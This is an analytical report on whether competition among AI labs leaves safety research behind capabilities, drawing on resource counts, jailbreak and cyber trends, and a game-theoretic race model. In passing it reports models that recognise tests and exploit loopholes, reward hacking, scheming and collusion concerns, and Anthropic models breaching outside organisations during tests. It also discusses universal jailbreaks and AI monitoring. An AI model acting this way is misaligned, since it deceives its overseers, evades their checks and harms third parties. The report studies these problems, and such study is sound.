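# Does a race to advanced AI leave safety research behind, and what do leaked ideas do to the race?

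## The claims to be judged, and the terms they use

Companies in the United States and China are competing to build more capable AI systems. Many researchers who study the risks of those systems fear that work to make them safe is falling behind, partly because of the competition. Some also worry that the methods behind the strongest systems soon reach other companies, so no developer can count on a lead long enough to slow down and be careful.

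These fears rest on a division between two kinds of work. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same with less computing power. A recent example is inference-time scaling, which lets a model use extra computing power on intermediate steps before giving its final answer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that the technique has produced especially large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. Safety research aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and to detect and limit harm when they do not. Developers test models for dangerous abilities before release, but Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Designing a test that a model cannot recognise as a test is one example of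 safety research. Alignment research is the part of safety research concerned with what a system aims to do, rather than, say, who might misuse it.

Safety research overlaps with other AI research. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, can make it both safer and easier to sell, but anyone who compares the two kinds of research by counting papers or salaries has to classify such work as one or the other.

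### Who is competing

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models among the most capable in the world. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, says three of them, Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini), dominated the market until recently. Meta and SpaceX also train models but have a smaller place in the market. Observers disagree on who leads. Pejic, who writes on finance and technology, sees a contest between Anthropic and Google because he expects OpenAI to have trouble raising money. Eight days earlier, Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, had named Anthropic and OpenAI as the two leaders and scored their models level. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026), in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* ("The AI race has quickened"), counted twelve major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7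 October and 18 November 2026, and 44 in the year to that date.

States also have a stake in the race. In a January 2026 essay excerpted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described China as "second only to the United States in AI capabilities." Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile write-up of a later essay, reports that in November he said American labs were rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. This is a competitor's own estimate of its lead, which is the time by which one developer is ahead of the next.

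From here on, "race" means a competition in which arriving earlier brings a reward, so each competitor gains by going faster. The companies avoid the word in public, as Siegler (2026) remarks in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, but the reward is easy to see. According to Pejic, money often leads directly to better models, so a company that attracts more capital this year can build a stronger model next year.

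### Where the concern came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early, general version of this concern in *Existential Risks* (2002). He started from the premise that probably nobody can prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because the world has many independent powers and no ban would be completely effective. But he thought people could still influence how fast different technologies arrive and, to some extent, in what order. He therefore proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, that would mean developing vaccines, protective gear and sensors ahead of biological weapons.

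In that proposal, Bostrom included superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies to hasten, because he thought humanity must face its dangers eventually and could use its help with other risks. He counted advances that help attack and defence equally as neutral, unless a country "we identify as responsible" made them, in which case he counted them as an advantage.

Muehlhauser and Salamon applied the idea within AI research in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They called it differential intellectual progress and proposed prioritizing progress that lowers risk over progress that raises it. For AI, this means speeding up safety work relative to capabilities work. The Alignment Forum's entry *Differential intellectual progress* gives the reasoning in terms of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's.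 Building a dangerous AGI requires only knowing how to build a general intelligence, while building a safe one also requires knowing how to make it safe. Capabilities progress therefore always brings the dangerous outcome nearer, but it brings the safe outcome within reach only if safety research has kept up.

The two bodies of knowledge cannot grow entirely separately, which weakens this reasoning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because that year's models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He compares this to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a lot about alignment from today's models. If he is right, some safety research cannot be done until the systems it studies exist, so part of any shortfall would occur even without a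 race.

### Three senses of lag

Lag is how far safety research falls behind capabilities research, and people measure it in three ways. They may compare the two fields' resources, meaning money, staff and computing power. They may compare the fields' rates of progress. Or they may judge adequacy, which is whether existing safety methods are good enough for the systems companies are building.

A claim about one of these can be true while the matching claim about another is false. For example, a company might have 900 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers. Safety lags nine to one in staff, but if the company makes software that sorts photographs, 100 safety researchers may be more than it needs. If the company then builds something far more powerful and moves 100 people from capabilities to safety, the ratio improves to four to one, but the safety methods may go from sufficient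 to badly inadequate.

In 2026, Anthropic reassigned more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security, as La Nación reports in *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. This shift in resources suggests a smaller lag in safety research at that company, but it doesn't show whether the company's safety methods are adequate for its next model.

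Safety research can also make progress while the protection it provides becomes less adequate, as some invented figures show. Suppose an AI system attempts 1,000 harmful actions in a year and a monitoring system catches 95 of every 100, so 50 get through. A year later, researchers have improved the monitor so that it catches 97 of every 100, but customers use the AI system so much more widely that it attempts 10,000 harmful actions, and 300 get through.

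Bengio and colleagues report a similar case from the real world. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, which is more effort than before, but that year it also became harder to test models reliably before release. Pointing to the new plans doesn't rebut the claim that the tests no longer work. Amodei mixes rate and adequacy when he says that capabilities should slow "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". "Keep up" suggests a comparison of speeds, but his concern is whether the safeguards will work when the systems arrive.

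### Leaked ideas and leaked standing

An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design knowledge that materially improves AI systems. Developers also need chips, data and trained weights (the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine what it does), but these are not algorithmic insights. In this report, a leak is any passage of an insight to people outside the lab that found it, including by theft or deliberate publication. In the best-known case, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT series on it.

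Outsiders can also learn how far along a developer is without learning how it got there. *AI #196*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reports that in November 2026 OpenAI disclosed how the perplexity of its models in initial training had improved over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as an even choice among eight words. Formally, perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. From these figures a rival can learn how good OpenAI's models are and how quickly they are improving, but not how OpenAI built them.

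OpenAI asked other companies to publish the same measure and proposed using it to pace development. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives some reason for unease about this. In its mathematical model, danger rises as competitors learn more about one another's capabilities. Disclosure may help if the companies use it to hold one another to an agreement, but it may do harm if they use it only to see who is close behind.

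The two kinds of leak often occur together. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model, rivals immediately learned something about its standing. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter, that three to five companies, all American, had been able to make frontier or near-frontier models, and that a Chinese company now could too. DeepSeek's R1 was also an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so outsiders could examine it. Even the news that a project succeeded reveals a little of the idea, because engineers who know that something can be done stop wondering whether to try.

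### The argument, link by link

With these terms in place, the argument comes to five claims:

1. Safety research lags behind capabilities research.
2. Competition causes the lag or makes it worse.
3. Solving safety before anyone builds the most powerful systems matters more than who builds them.
4. Ideas spread fast between labs and to the public.
5. Their spread changes how risky the race is.

A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. For instance, someone who thinks safety research lags because it is hard has little reason to expect a truce between companies to close the gap, though a truce might still give researchers more time.

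If existing safety methods were good enough for the systems being built, the claim that safety research lags would be false in the sense that matters most, regardless of budgets. The claim could also become false later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

Blaming competition assumes that a developer without rivals would have left a smaller gap. That is open to doubt, since Bengio and colleagues describe evidence on risks as slow to emerge and difficult to assess, which would be a problem for a monopolist too. The argument for blaming competition usually relies on the idea of a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing only its own choice. Suppose two companies share a market worth 100, and each can test its new model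 fully or cut the testing short. If both do the same, they release together and sell 50 each. If only one cuts testing, it releases first and sells 80, leaving 20 for the other. Cutting also costs the company that does it an expected 15 in accidents. When both test fully, each earns 50, but either could earn 65 by cutting alone. When both cut, each earns 35, and a company that returned to full testing alone would earn only 20. So both cut testing, even though each would earn more if both tested fully.

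The outcome depends on how much the company itself loses from accidents. If that loss is above 30, the company does better by testing fully, whatever its rival does. Harm to outsiders makes no difference unless courts, regulators or customers make the company pay for it. In Quartz's paraphrase, Amodei's essay of January 2026 describes the real-world version, in which the prize is so glittering that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow down.

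Competition might also push companies to adopt responsible practices, which Amodei calls a race to the top. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices won them over, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the example above, the risk of losing recruits would make cutting less attractive. He grants that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real" and that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi builds on the second point, arguing that Anthropic also draws others into a race to superintelligence, which isn't worth it if the "top" is itself inadequate. Several labs paused or delayed some work in 2026, so labs can at least sometimes resist the pressure to hurry.

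The claim that safety matters more than who wins the race rests on the point that a developer that cannot control its system cannot use it to carry out its plans, good or bad. The claim weakens as loss of control becomes less likely, because the owner's intentions then decide more of what happens. Amodei rejects an outright pause, partly because he holds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. thezvi answers that the American lead over China is large enough to make this objection to a pause weaker than it sounds.

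A rival's quick success does not prove that ideas leaked. Benaich (2026) notes in *The State of AI Report 2026* that DeepSeek-R1 surpassed OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek's engineers could in principle have done this with published ideas, their own discoveries, or distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the other's abilities. The claim about the spread of ideas fails if labs mostly catch up through their own work.

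Ideas could spread within days and still leave the race as risky as before. Amodei told ChinaTalk that whether DeepSeek kept making near-frontier models would depend on how many chips it could get. If chips determine who is ahead, a shared technique may move all the competitors forward without changing their order. When a leak does affect the race, it could make it more or less risky. It can shorten the leader's lead and take away time the leader might have spent on safety. It can also reduce the reason to rush, since a company that cannot keep a discovery to itself gains less by making it first. Some of what leaks is safety research, which Amodei wants rivals to copy.

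## How to measure whether safety research lags behind capabilities

### Resources

Most figures on the resources behind safety research come from second-hand sources. One summary, posted to an online forum in 2026, lists about 1,250 safety researchers worldwide, more than 17,000 staff at frontier companies, and a safety share of 3.3% among AI papers published in 2023. The first number is about 7.4% of the second, but this isn't the share of company staff who work on safety, because the first number also counts researchers outside those companies.

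The figure of 1,250 started as a 2025 count of about 600 full-time workers in technical safety research and 500 in areas such as policy, governance and advocacy. The person who made the count looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then chose a number by intuition. The forum summary added 100 people for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, and 50 for Safeguarded AI, a British research programme. So about 500 of the 1,250 people described as researchers do no technical research. But the count can also miss company staff who spend only part of their time on safety.

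Most of the 17,000 comes from headcounts that Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps for AI companies. Another 3,000 are people at Meta's superintelligence lab. The total covers all employees, including sales and accounting staff. The numerator is a worldwide count that includes governments and charities, while the denominator counts only companies. Safety staff at those companies are counted in both.

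The share of safety researchers depends heavily on the denominator. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 400 of the 1,250 work at the frontier companies, and 5,000 of the companies' 17,000 employees do research. Safety researchers would then make up 2.4% of the companies' staff but 8% of their researchers. The second ratio is closer to what people mean when they ask how labs divide their research effort, but it can't be calculated from the two headcounts alone.

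The share of safety researchers is far smaller when measured against all AI researchers and engineers worldwide. The forum summary estimates at most one safety researcher for every 300 of them, but this figure relies on a Tencent estimate that Bloomberg reported in February 2018. Tencent didn't explain its method, and both groups have grown since.

Safety research looks even smaller when measured by funding. The same summary puts worldwide safety funding below 1% of the equity that frontier companies raise in a year, and at about 0.2% once the cost of building data centres is added to that equity. But data centres also serve paying customers, so counting their whole cost as capabilities research inflates the difference. Safety research may also need less money for the same amount of work, since a team that tests a finished model doesn't have to pay to train it. And a company's total spending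 on data centres doesn't show how much computing power each research team gets to use.

Papers are easier to count, once somebody has defined what a safety paper is. The 3.3% figure comes from the Research Almanac of the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. ETO explains that no authoritative definition of AI safety research exists, so its staff wrote their own. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, the definition is very broad, and the model they trained to find matching articles sometimes produces false positives. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* shows that the definition covers clusters of work on algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning. Many people who worry about losing control of AI would leave some of that out.

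Even on this generous definition, safety made up only about 2% of AI research between 2018 and 2023. The number of safety articles grew 312% over those years, which is how the share for 2023 alone could be higher than the average. In newer data, ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors for 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. In ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine make up roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about two million AI articles. Safety's share is then roughly 2.8%.

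*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, published in 2026, uses a narrower definition of safety that excludes fairness, truthfulness and explainability, which it counts separately. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) by title and abstract, and found 2,328 safety papers.

| Count | What it covers | Years | Safety share |
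|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | English-language AI articles, broad definition | 2018–2023 | about 2% |
| ETO | the same, calculated from its later figures | 2019–2024 | about 2.8% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | three conferences, narrow definition | 2019 | 0.3% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | the same, before NeurIPS 2026 | 2026 | 8.3% |

The rise from 0.3% to 8.3% is large, but safety's share of papers can rise even as the gap between the number of safety papers and other papers widens. The conferences accepted 9 safety papers in 2019 and 999 in the part of 2026 that the count covers. The percentages imply about 3,000 other papers in 2019 and about 11,000 in 2026. The number of safety papers therefore rose by 990 between the two counts, while the number of other papers rose by about 8,000.

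The conference figures also conflict with the headcounts. Safety papers at these conferences nearly doubled each year on average, whereas the 2025 count of technical safety staff fits growth of 21% a year, slower than most estimates for AI research as a whole. One explanation is that much of the new work comes from people the staff count doesn't cover. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers involved a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 papers with searchable text in 2026. If university researchers who never worked at a safety organisation now write most of the papers, a headcount based on a list of such organisations will understate how fast the field is growing.

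The papers' topics matter as well. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, accounts for 657 of the 2,328 papers. Scheming and deception account for 34, and control, which looks for ways to use an AI safely even if it is working against its developers, accounts for 9. Both subjects are among the most important if the fear is a system that hides its aims. Their counts are low partly because a lot of safety work appears in preprints, reports and blog posts that never go to a conference. Companies can also leave capabilities research unpublished, so safety's share of papers may overstate or understate its share of research effort.

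### Rate of progress

To compare how fast safety and capabilities are improving, we need a measure of safety that outsiders can repeat over time. The best independent measure so far is how long an expert takes to defeat a model's safeguards, which are meant to stop users from getting harmful help. Safeguards include training the model to refuse and running separate programs that monitor the conversation. An attack that gets around them is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works across a range of harmful requests.

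The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes tests of two leading systems, released six months apart, in which testers tried to extract answers that could help someone misuse biology. An expert got such answers from the first system in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The time needed therefore doubled more than five times in six months, or about once every five weeks.

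The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures AI capability in cybersecurity by the length of task a model can complete alone, where length means the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a February 2026 estimate of the doubling time as 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would multiply by about 2.8 at the first rate and about 5.9 at the second. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

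The safeguard figure compares just two systems, on biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects, so these numbers can't support the conclusion that safeguards improved several times faster than capabilities. AISI's testers usually found jailbreaks for other subjects much more easily, and they saw far less progress in open-weight models, whose users can easily remove the trained refusals and turn off any monitoring. They also found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested, and the answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

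The two scales have no common unit either. Seven hours of expert effort is a serious obstacle to someone working alone, but once an attack is public, as with the first system, the next person needs only minutes. Nobody knows how many extra hours of resistance would offset a doubling in the length of the cyberattacks a model can carry out.

The capability trend also has problems, most of which suggest that it underestimates what models can do. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, to keep results comparable over the years, but recent models do better with more. Only six tasks in the set would take an expert eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test can't measure how much further its abilities extend.

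Developers have since reported further gains in their safeguards. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that Anthropic's automated attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time against its Fable model and 56.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8. A public bounty for breaking Fable drew about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of effort. It found no universal jailbreaks and two that worked only for a specific task. The companies designed these tests themselves, and Anthropic calls most of the tasks in its automated attacks simple and unrepresentative of real use. The results still point in the same direction as AISI's earlier independent findings.

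Such results are hard to compare across companies because developers seldom publish results from the same safety tests. Almost all leading developers report scores on capability benchmarks, such as MMLU for general knowledge and SWE-bench for fixing software. According to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, far fewer report results on benchmarks for responsible AI, which covers safety, fairness and privacy. AI News describes the chapter's table of safety results as mostly empty. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had scores on more than two of the listed benchmarks, and only GPT-5.2 had a score on StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to jailbreaks.

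Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* includes this in a headline finding that responsible AI is not keeping pace with capability. The empty table is weaker evidence for that than it looks, because a company that tests its models thoroughly with private methods, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the cases above, leaves the same blank cell as a company that runs no tests. The blanks do show that outsiders can follow progress in capabilities from published scores but mostly can't do the same for safety.

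#### When a safety score measures capability

Some safety benchmarks largely measure how capable a model is, so even a full table would not settle whether safety research lags behind capabilities. Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues documented this problem in *Safetywashing* (2024). They collected dozens of language models' scores on a range of capability benchmarks and combined them into a single capability score. This score was the first principal component, the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. They then checked how closely the models' ranking on that score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

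They did this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. With *n* models and no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank in the same order on capability and safety, except that the last two swap places. Two of the differences are then 1 and the rest are 0, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

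Several well-known safety benchmarks had a correlation of about 0.8 with capability, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests whether it recognises moral judgements that most people share. Measures of bias and of resistance to jailbreaks were much less correlated with capability. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were rated less safe because they knew more. The paper's title, "Safetywashing", refers to the risk that developers present an ordinary gain in capability as progress in safety.

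An improvement on a safety benchmark can be real even if scores correlate strongly with capability. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better, whatever the cause. But measuring lag with such a benchmark will make safety appear to have kept up, because the score would have risen with capability even if nobody had done any safety research.

Later evidence on jailbreaks agrees with the paper. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. It found an R² of 0.097, meaning that a straight-line fit to GPQA scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance. AISI's explanation is that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money a company puts into them. If so, the split of resources between safety and capabilities matters a good deal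 for progress on this kind of safety, and more than it does for safety benchmarks that improve as models become more capable.

Stanford HAI cites recent studies in which training to improve one dimension of responsible AI, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse. Anyone combining these dimensions into a single rate of progress on "safety" would have to decide how much loss of privacy to accept for a gain in fairness, and researchers don't yet understand these trade-offs well.

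### Adequacy

An improved monitor can still let more harm through, as in the earlier example, because expected harm depends on more than the failure rate. It is roughly *N* × *p* × *D*, where *N* is the number of occasions on which a failure could happen, *p* is the chance of failure on each one, and *D* is the average damage per failure. OpenAI's refusal figures imply that *p* on its jailbreak tests fell from 41% to 8.5%, a 4.8-fold improvement. If Astra's greater abilities and wider use multiplied *N* × *D* by more than 4.8, expected harm would still rise.

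*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) is by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI. Barak drew the graphs from intuition, without data. One shows capabilities rising exponentially. He thinks alignment is improving too, with more capable models better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow the written specification of how they should behave. But he thinks the improvement is too small for the higher stakes that come with more capable systems. The unsolved problems he lists include dishonesty, vulnerability to attacks and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well on a task without doing what its trainers wanted. He adds that researchers have mostly studied a single model in a single conversation, whereas companies now also need to align and monitor very large numbers of agents working at once.

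His best news is that alignment has continued to improve beyond the point where people can reliably supervise everything a model does. He attributes this to models having shown no very significant scheming or collusion, which lets developers use some models to monitor others. He says a lot depends on this continuing. If models did start to scheme, he expects it would be hard even to measure their alignment, because they already know a good deal about their situation.

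Bengio and colleagues describe the problem of models recognizing when they are being tested. Even if a model is not scheming, this could prevent a developer from finding out whether its safety methods are adequate.

Anthropic described a similar case in September 2026, when it published an assessment of the misalignment behind several incidents in which its models had breached outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. It found that a type of faulty reasoning involved in the incidents, which it calls biased reasoning, had become less common across its released models over time, and it suspects that updated training was responsible. Yet its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic has since added tests aimed at these behaviours, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, but says that finding the most worrying behaviours before release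 remains difficult.

A company's admission that its own checks failed is stronger evidence than a favourable score, because the company has little to gain from making it. This admission comes from only one company, so it doesn't establish how often such failures go unnoticed elsewhere. Stanford HAI reports that several frontier models earned ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, under ordinary use, but every model tested did worse when testers tried to jailbreak it.

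Estimates of adequacy can also easily be too pessimistic. The forum summary that supplied the staff figures takes a failure rate of 0.4% from a test of one alignment method and applies it to the tens of millions of requests that frontier models receive each day, which gives more than 100,000 failures a day. But the researchers designed that test to provoke misbehaviour, and most requests do not resemble it. If there were 30 million requests a day and one in 10,000 resembled the test, there would be 3,000 dangerous requests and about 12 failures. Twelve could still be far too many if each involved an agent with access to a bank's computers, so the seriousness of each failure matters at least as much as the total.

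### How fast safety research could go

Most of these measures assume that safety research will continue at about its current speed. The main evidence that it could speed up comes from experiments in which AI agents do the research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) notes that frontier models now help to develop their successors, and examines whether they can help alignment researchers as much.

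*Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) compares human researchers with AI agents on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model trains a stronger one. The problem stands in for a future in which people must train systems more capable than they are. Researchers score it by the performance gap recovered, where 0% means the stronger model does no better than its weak teacher and 100% means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Human researchers reached 23% in seven days, while nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 97% in five. The agents' work took 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. If safety researchers can buy useful work at that price, counting people will become a poor measure of how much safety research is being done.

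In August 2026 Anthropic reported a second study, on a task closer to what a lab does before releasing a model. Agents had to find better ways to do post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text. Each time, they tried to reduce one of ten known alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks. Anthropic scores the results by "safety headroom closed", which is how much of the gap between a model's starting score and a perfect score a method closes. For example, if a model is honest in 60 of 100 test situations, a method that closes 85% of the headroom raises that to 94, and one that closes 20% raises it to 68.

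Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while human researchers closed 20%. For all ten failures, the agents found methods that improved the target benchmark without reducing the model's capabilities. The best methods also worked on alignment benchmarks the agents had not seen, and on Petri, a tool that puts a model through long simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. They remained effective on models more than four times as large as the ones the agents had practised on.

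An agent that improves a score by repeated trial may learn to satisfy the test without fixing the underlying problem. Passing the unseen benchmarks makes that less likely. The comparison with people is harder to interpret. The agents refined their methods through many rounds of testing, while the human side consisted of ideas from experienced researchers, so some of the difference may come from the number of attempts rather than the quality of the ideas. Anthropic also ran the study on its own models and has an interest in the result.

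The choice of task is a bigger limit. Each of the ten failures already had a name and a benchmark, so the agents could try something, check the score and try again. No test before release had revealed the misalignment behind Anthropic's security incidents, so an agent would have had no score to improve. Automated research of this kind should help most with problems people can already measure.

Barak argued in March against leaving alignment to automated researchers. He expects progress to come from many rounds of experiments that turn more computing power into better honesty, monitoring and obedience, with AI as an assistant, rather than from one clever missing idea that an AI might supply. The August study fits that view quite well, since the agents were good at repeated experiment. It doesn't answer his other objection, that companies will go on deploying AI in more important roles, including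 capabilities research, while the automated researchers are at work.

If AI tools double the speed of safety research but triple the speed of capabilities research, safety research falls further behind despite moving faster. The Anthropic studies measure only the speedup in safety research.

### Where each comparison stands

Capabilities research has far more resources than safety research by any of these counts, though nobody outside the companies can say how much more. Safety's share of conference papers has grown quickly, but the ratio most relevant to a claim about competition is how each lab divides its own researchers and computing power between the two, which the public counts don't include.

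The evidence doesn't support a general claim that safety research is progressing more slowly than capabilities, or that it is keeping up. Resistance to jailbreaks has improved fast where companies have worked on it and much less elsewhere, and some of the safety scores that rose alongside capabilities would have risen without any safety research.

The case that safety research lags behind capabilities is strongest when the measure is whether safety methods are adequate. This measure doesn't depend on a disputed total to compare safety research with, and some of the evidence comes from developers who had reason to report the opposite. The size of the shortfall is still a matter of judgement, because the tests that would measure it are among the methods that have proved unreliable.

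## How competition can reduce safety effort: models and experiments

A shortfall in safety methods could have causes other than competition, and nobody can rerun the past few years with only one AI company to check. Researchers have instead built mathematical models of the race and, more recently, paid people to play a simplified version of it.

In the earlier example, two companies sharing a market could each either test fully or cut testing short. In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, each competitor can choose any level of safety. We can use the model to calculate how the risk changes with the number of competitors, how much they mind losing, and what they know about one another.

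### The 2013 model

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and *µ*, and then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the AI first. The AI succeeds with probability equal to the winner's *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

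Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, suggests that companies might prefer a rival's success to a disaster because arriving first may not be a very large advantage, or because a disaster may threaten the wider economy they all depend on.

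The number *µ* measures how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If *µ* is 10, that rarely changes who wins. If *µ* is 0.5, the least capable team can beat the most capable one by dropping its precautions while the other keeps them.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers at the time, who knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. All teams then choose the same *s*. To find it, suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*.

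Its score rises by *ε*, so it now wins in the cases where it would have lost to its best rival by less than *ε*. Its capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *µ*, so the chance of such a narrow defeat is *ε*/*µ*, however many rivals it has. Winning is worth *s* to the team and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the expected gain from the cut is *εse*/*µ*. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*. In those cases the cut adds *ε* to the chance of a disaster, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*.

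Teams keep cutting safety as long as *se*/*µ* is larger than 1/*n*. They stop at the Nash equilibrium, *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If *µ* is at least *en*, no team gains by cutting below full safety, so every team chooses *s* = 1 and the risk of disaster is zero.

With two teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, the formula gives *s* = 1 and no risk. If one team cuts its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 50.5%. This is a 1% relative increase, which the 1% loss of safety cancels, so the team gains nothing. With five teams, the same cut raises a team's chance from 20% to 20.5%, a relative increase of 2.5%, while still reducing its safety by only 1%. All five teams therefore cut safety until *s* = 0.4, where cutting another 0.01 would remove 2.5% of their remaining safety and cancel the gain. The risk of disaster is then 60%.

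### What the teams know about one another

If each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals', a weak team cuts safety further than a strong one, because it seldom wins and so loses little by making its win more dangerous. The gain and loss from cutting safety now balance when *se*(*n* − 1) = *x*(1 − *s*′), where *s*′ is the rate at which the chosen safety rises with capability. This rate matters because stronger teams also choose more safety, which brings the teams' scores closer together and lets a team overtake more rivals with a small cut. The solution is *s* = *x*/*k*, up to a maximum of 1, where *k* = *en* − *e* + 1.

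For two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, *k* is 2. A team with capability 2 takes full precautions, and a team with capability 1 chooses *s* = 0.5. The stronger team still wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 1/3, compared with zero when the teams knew nothing.

If every team knows every team's capability, the result depends on the capability gap *Δ* between the leader and the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, and winning would then be worth that same amount to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*, so the leader can raise its safety to that level without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. For example, with *e* = 0.5 and a gap of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety of 0.8. The runner-up would have to drop to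 just below 0.4 to win, and letting the leader win is already worth 0.4 to it.

| What teams know | Safety, up to a maximum of 1 | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | *µ*/(*en*) | 1 − *µ*/(*en*) if *µ* < *en*; otherwise 0 |
| Own capability | *x*/*k* | 1 − *µn*/((*n* + 1)*k*) if *µ* < *k*; otherwise *k*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ) |
| Every capability | *Δ*/*e* (the leader's) | 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if *µ* < *e*; otherwise the same plus (*µ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ) |

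These formulas give the following risks:

| Teams | *e* | *µ* | Know nothing | Know own capability | Know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 33% | 42% (5/12) |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 8% | 23% |
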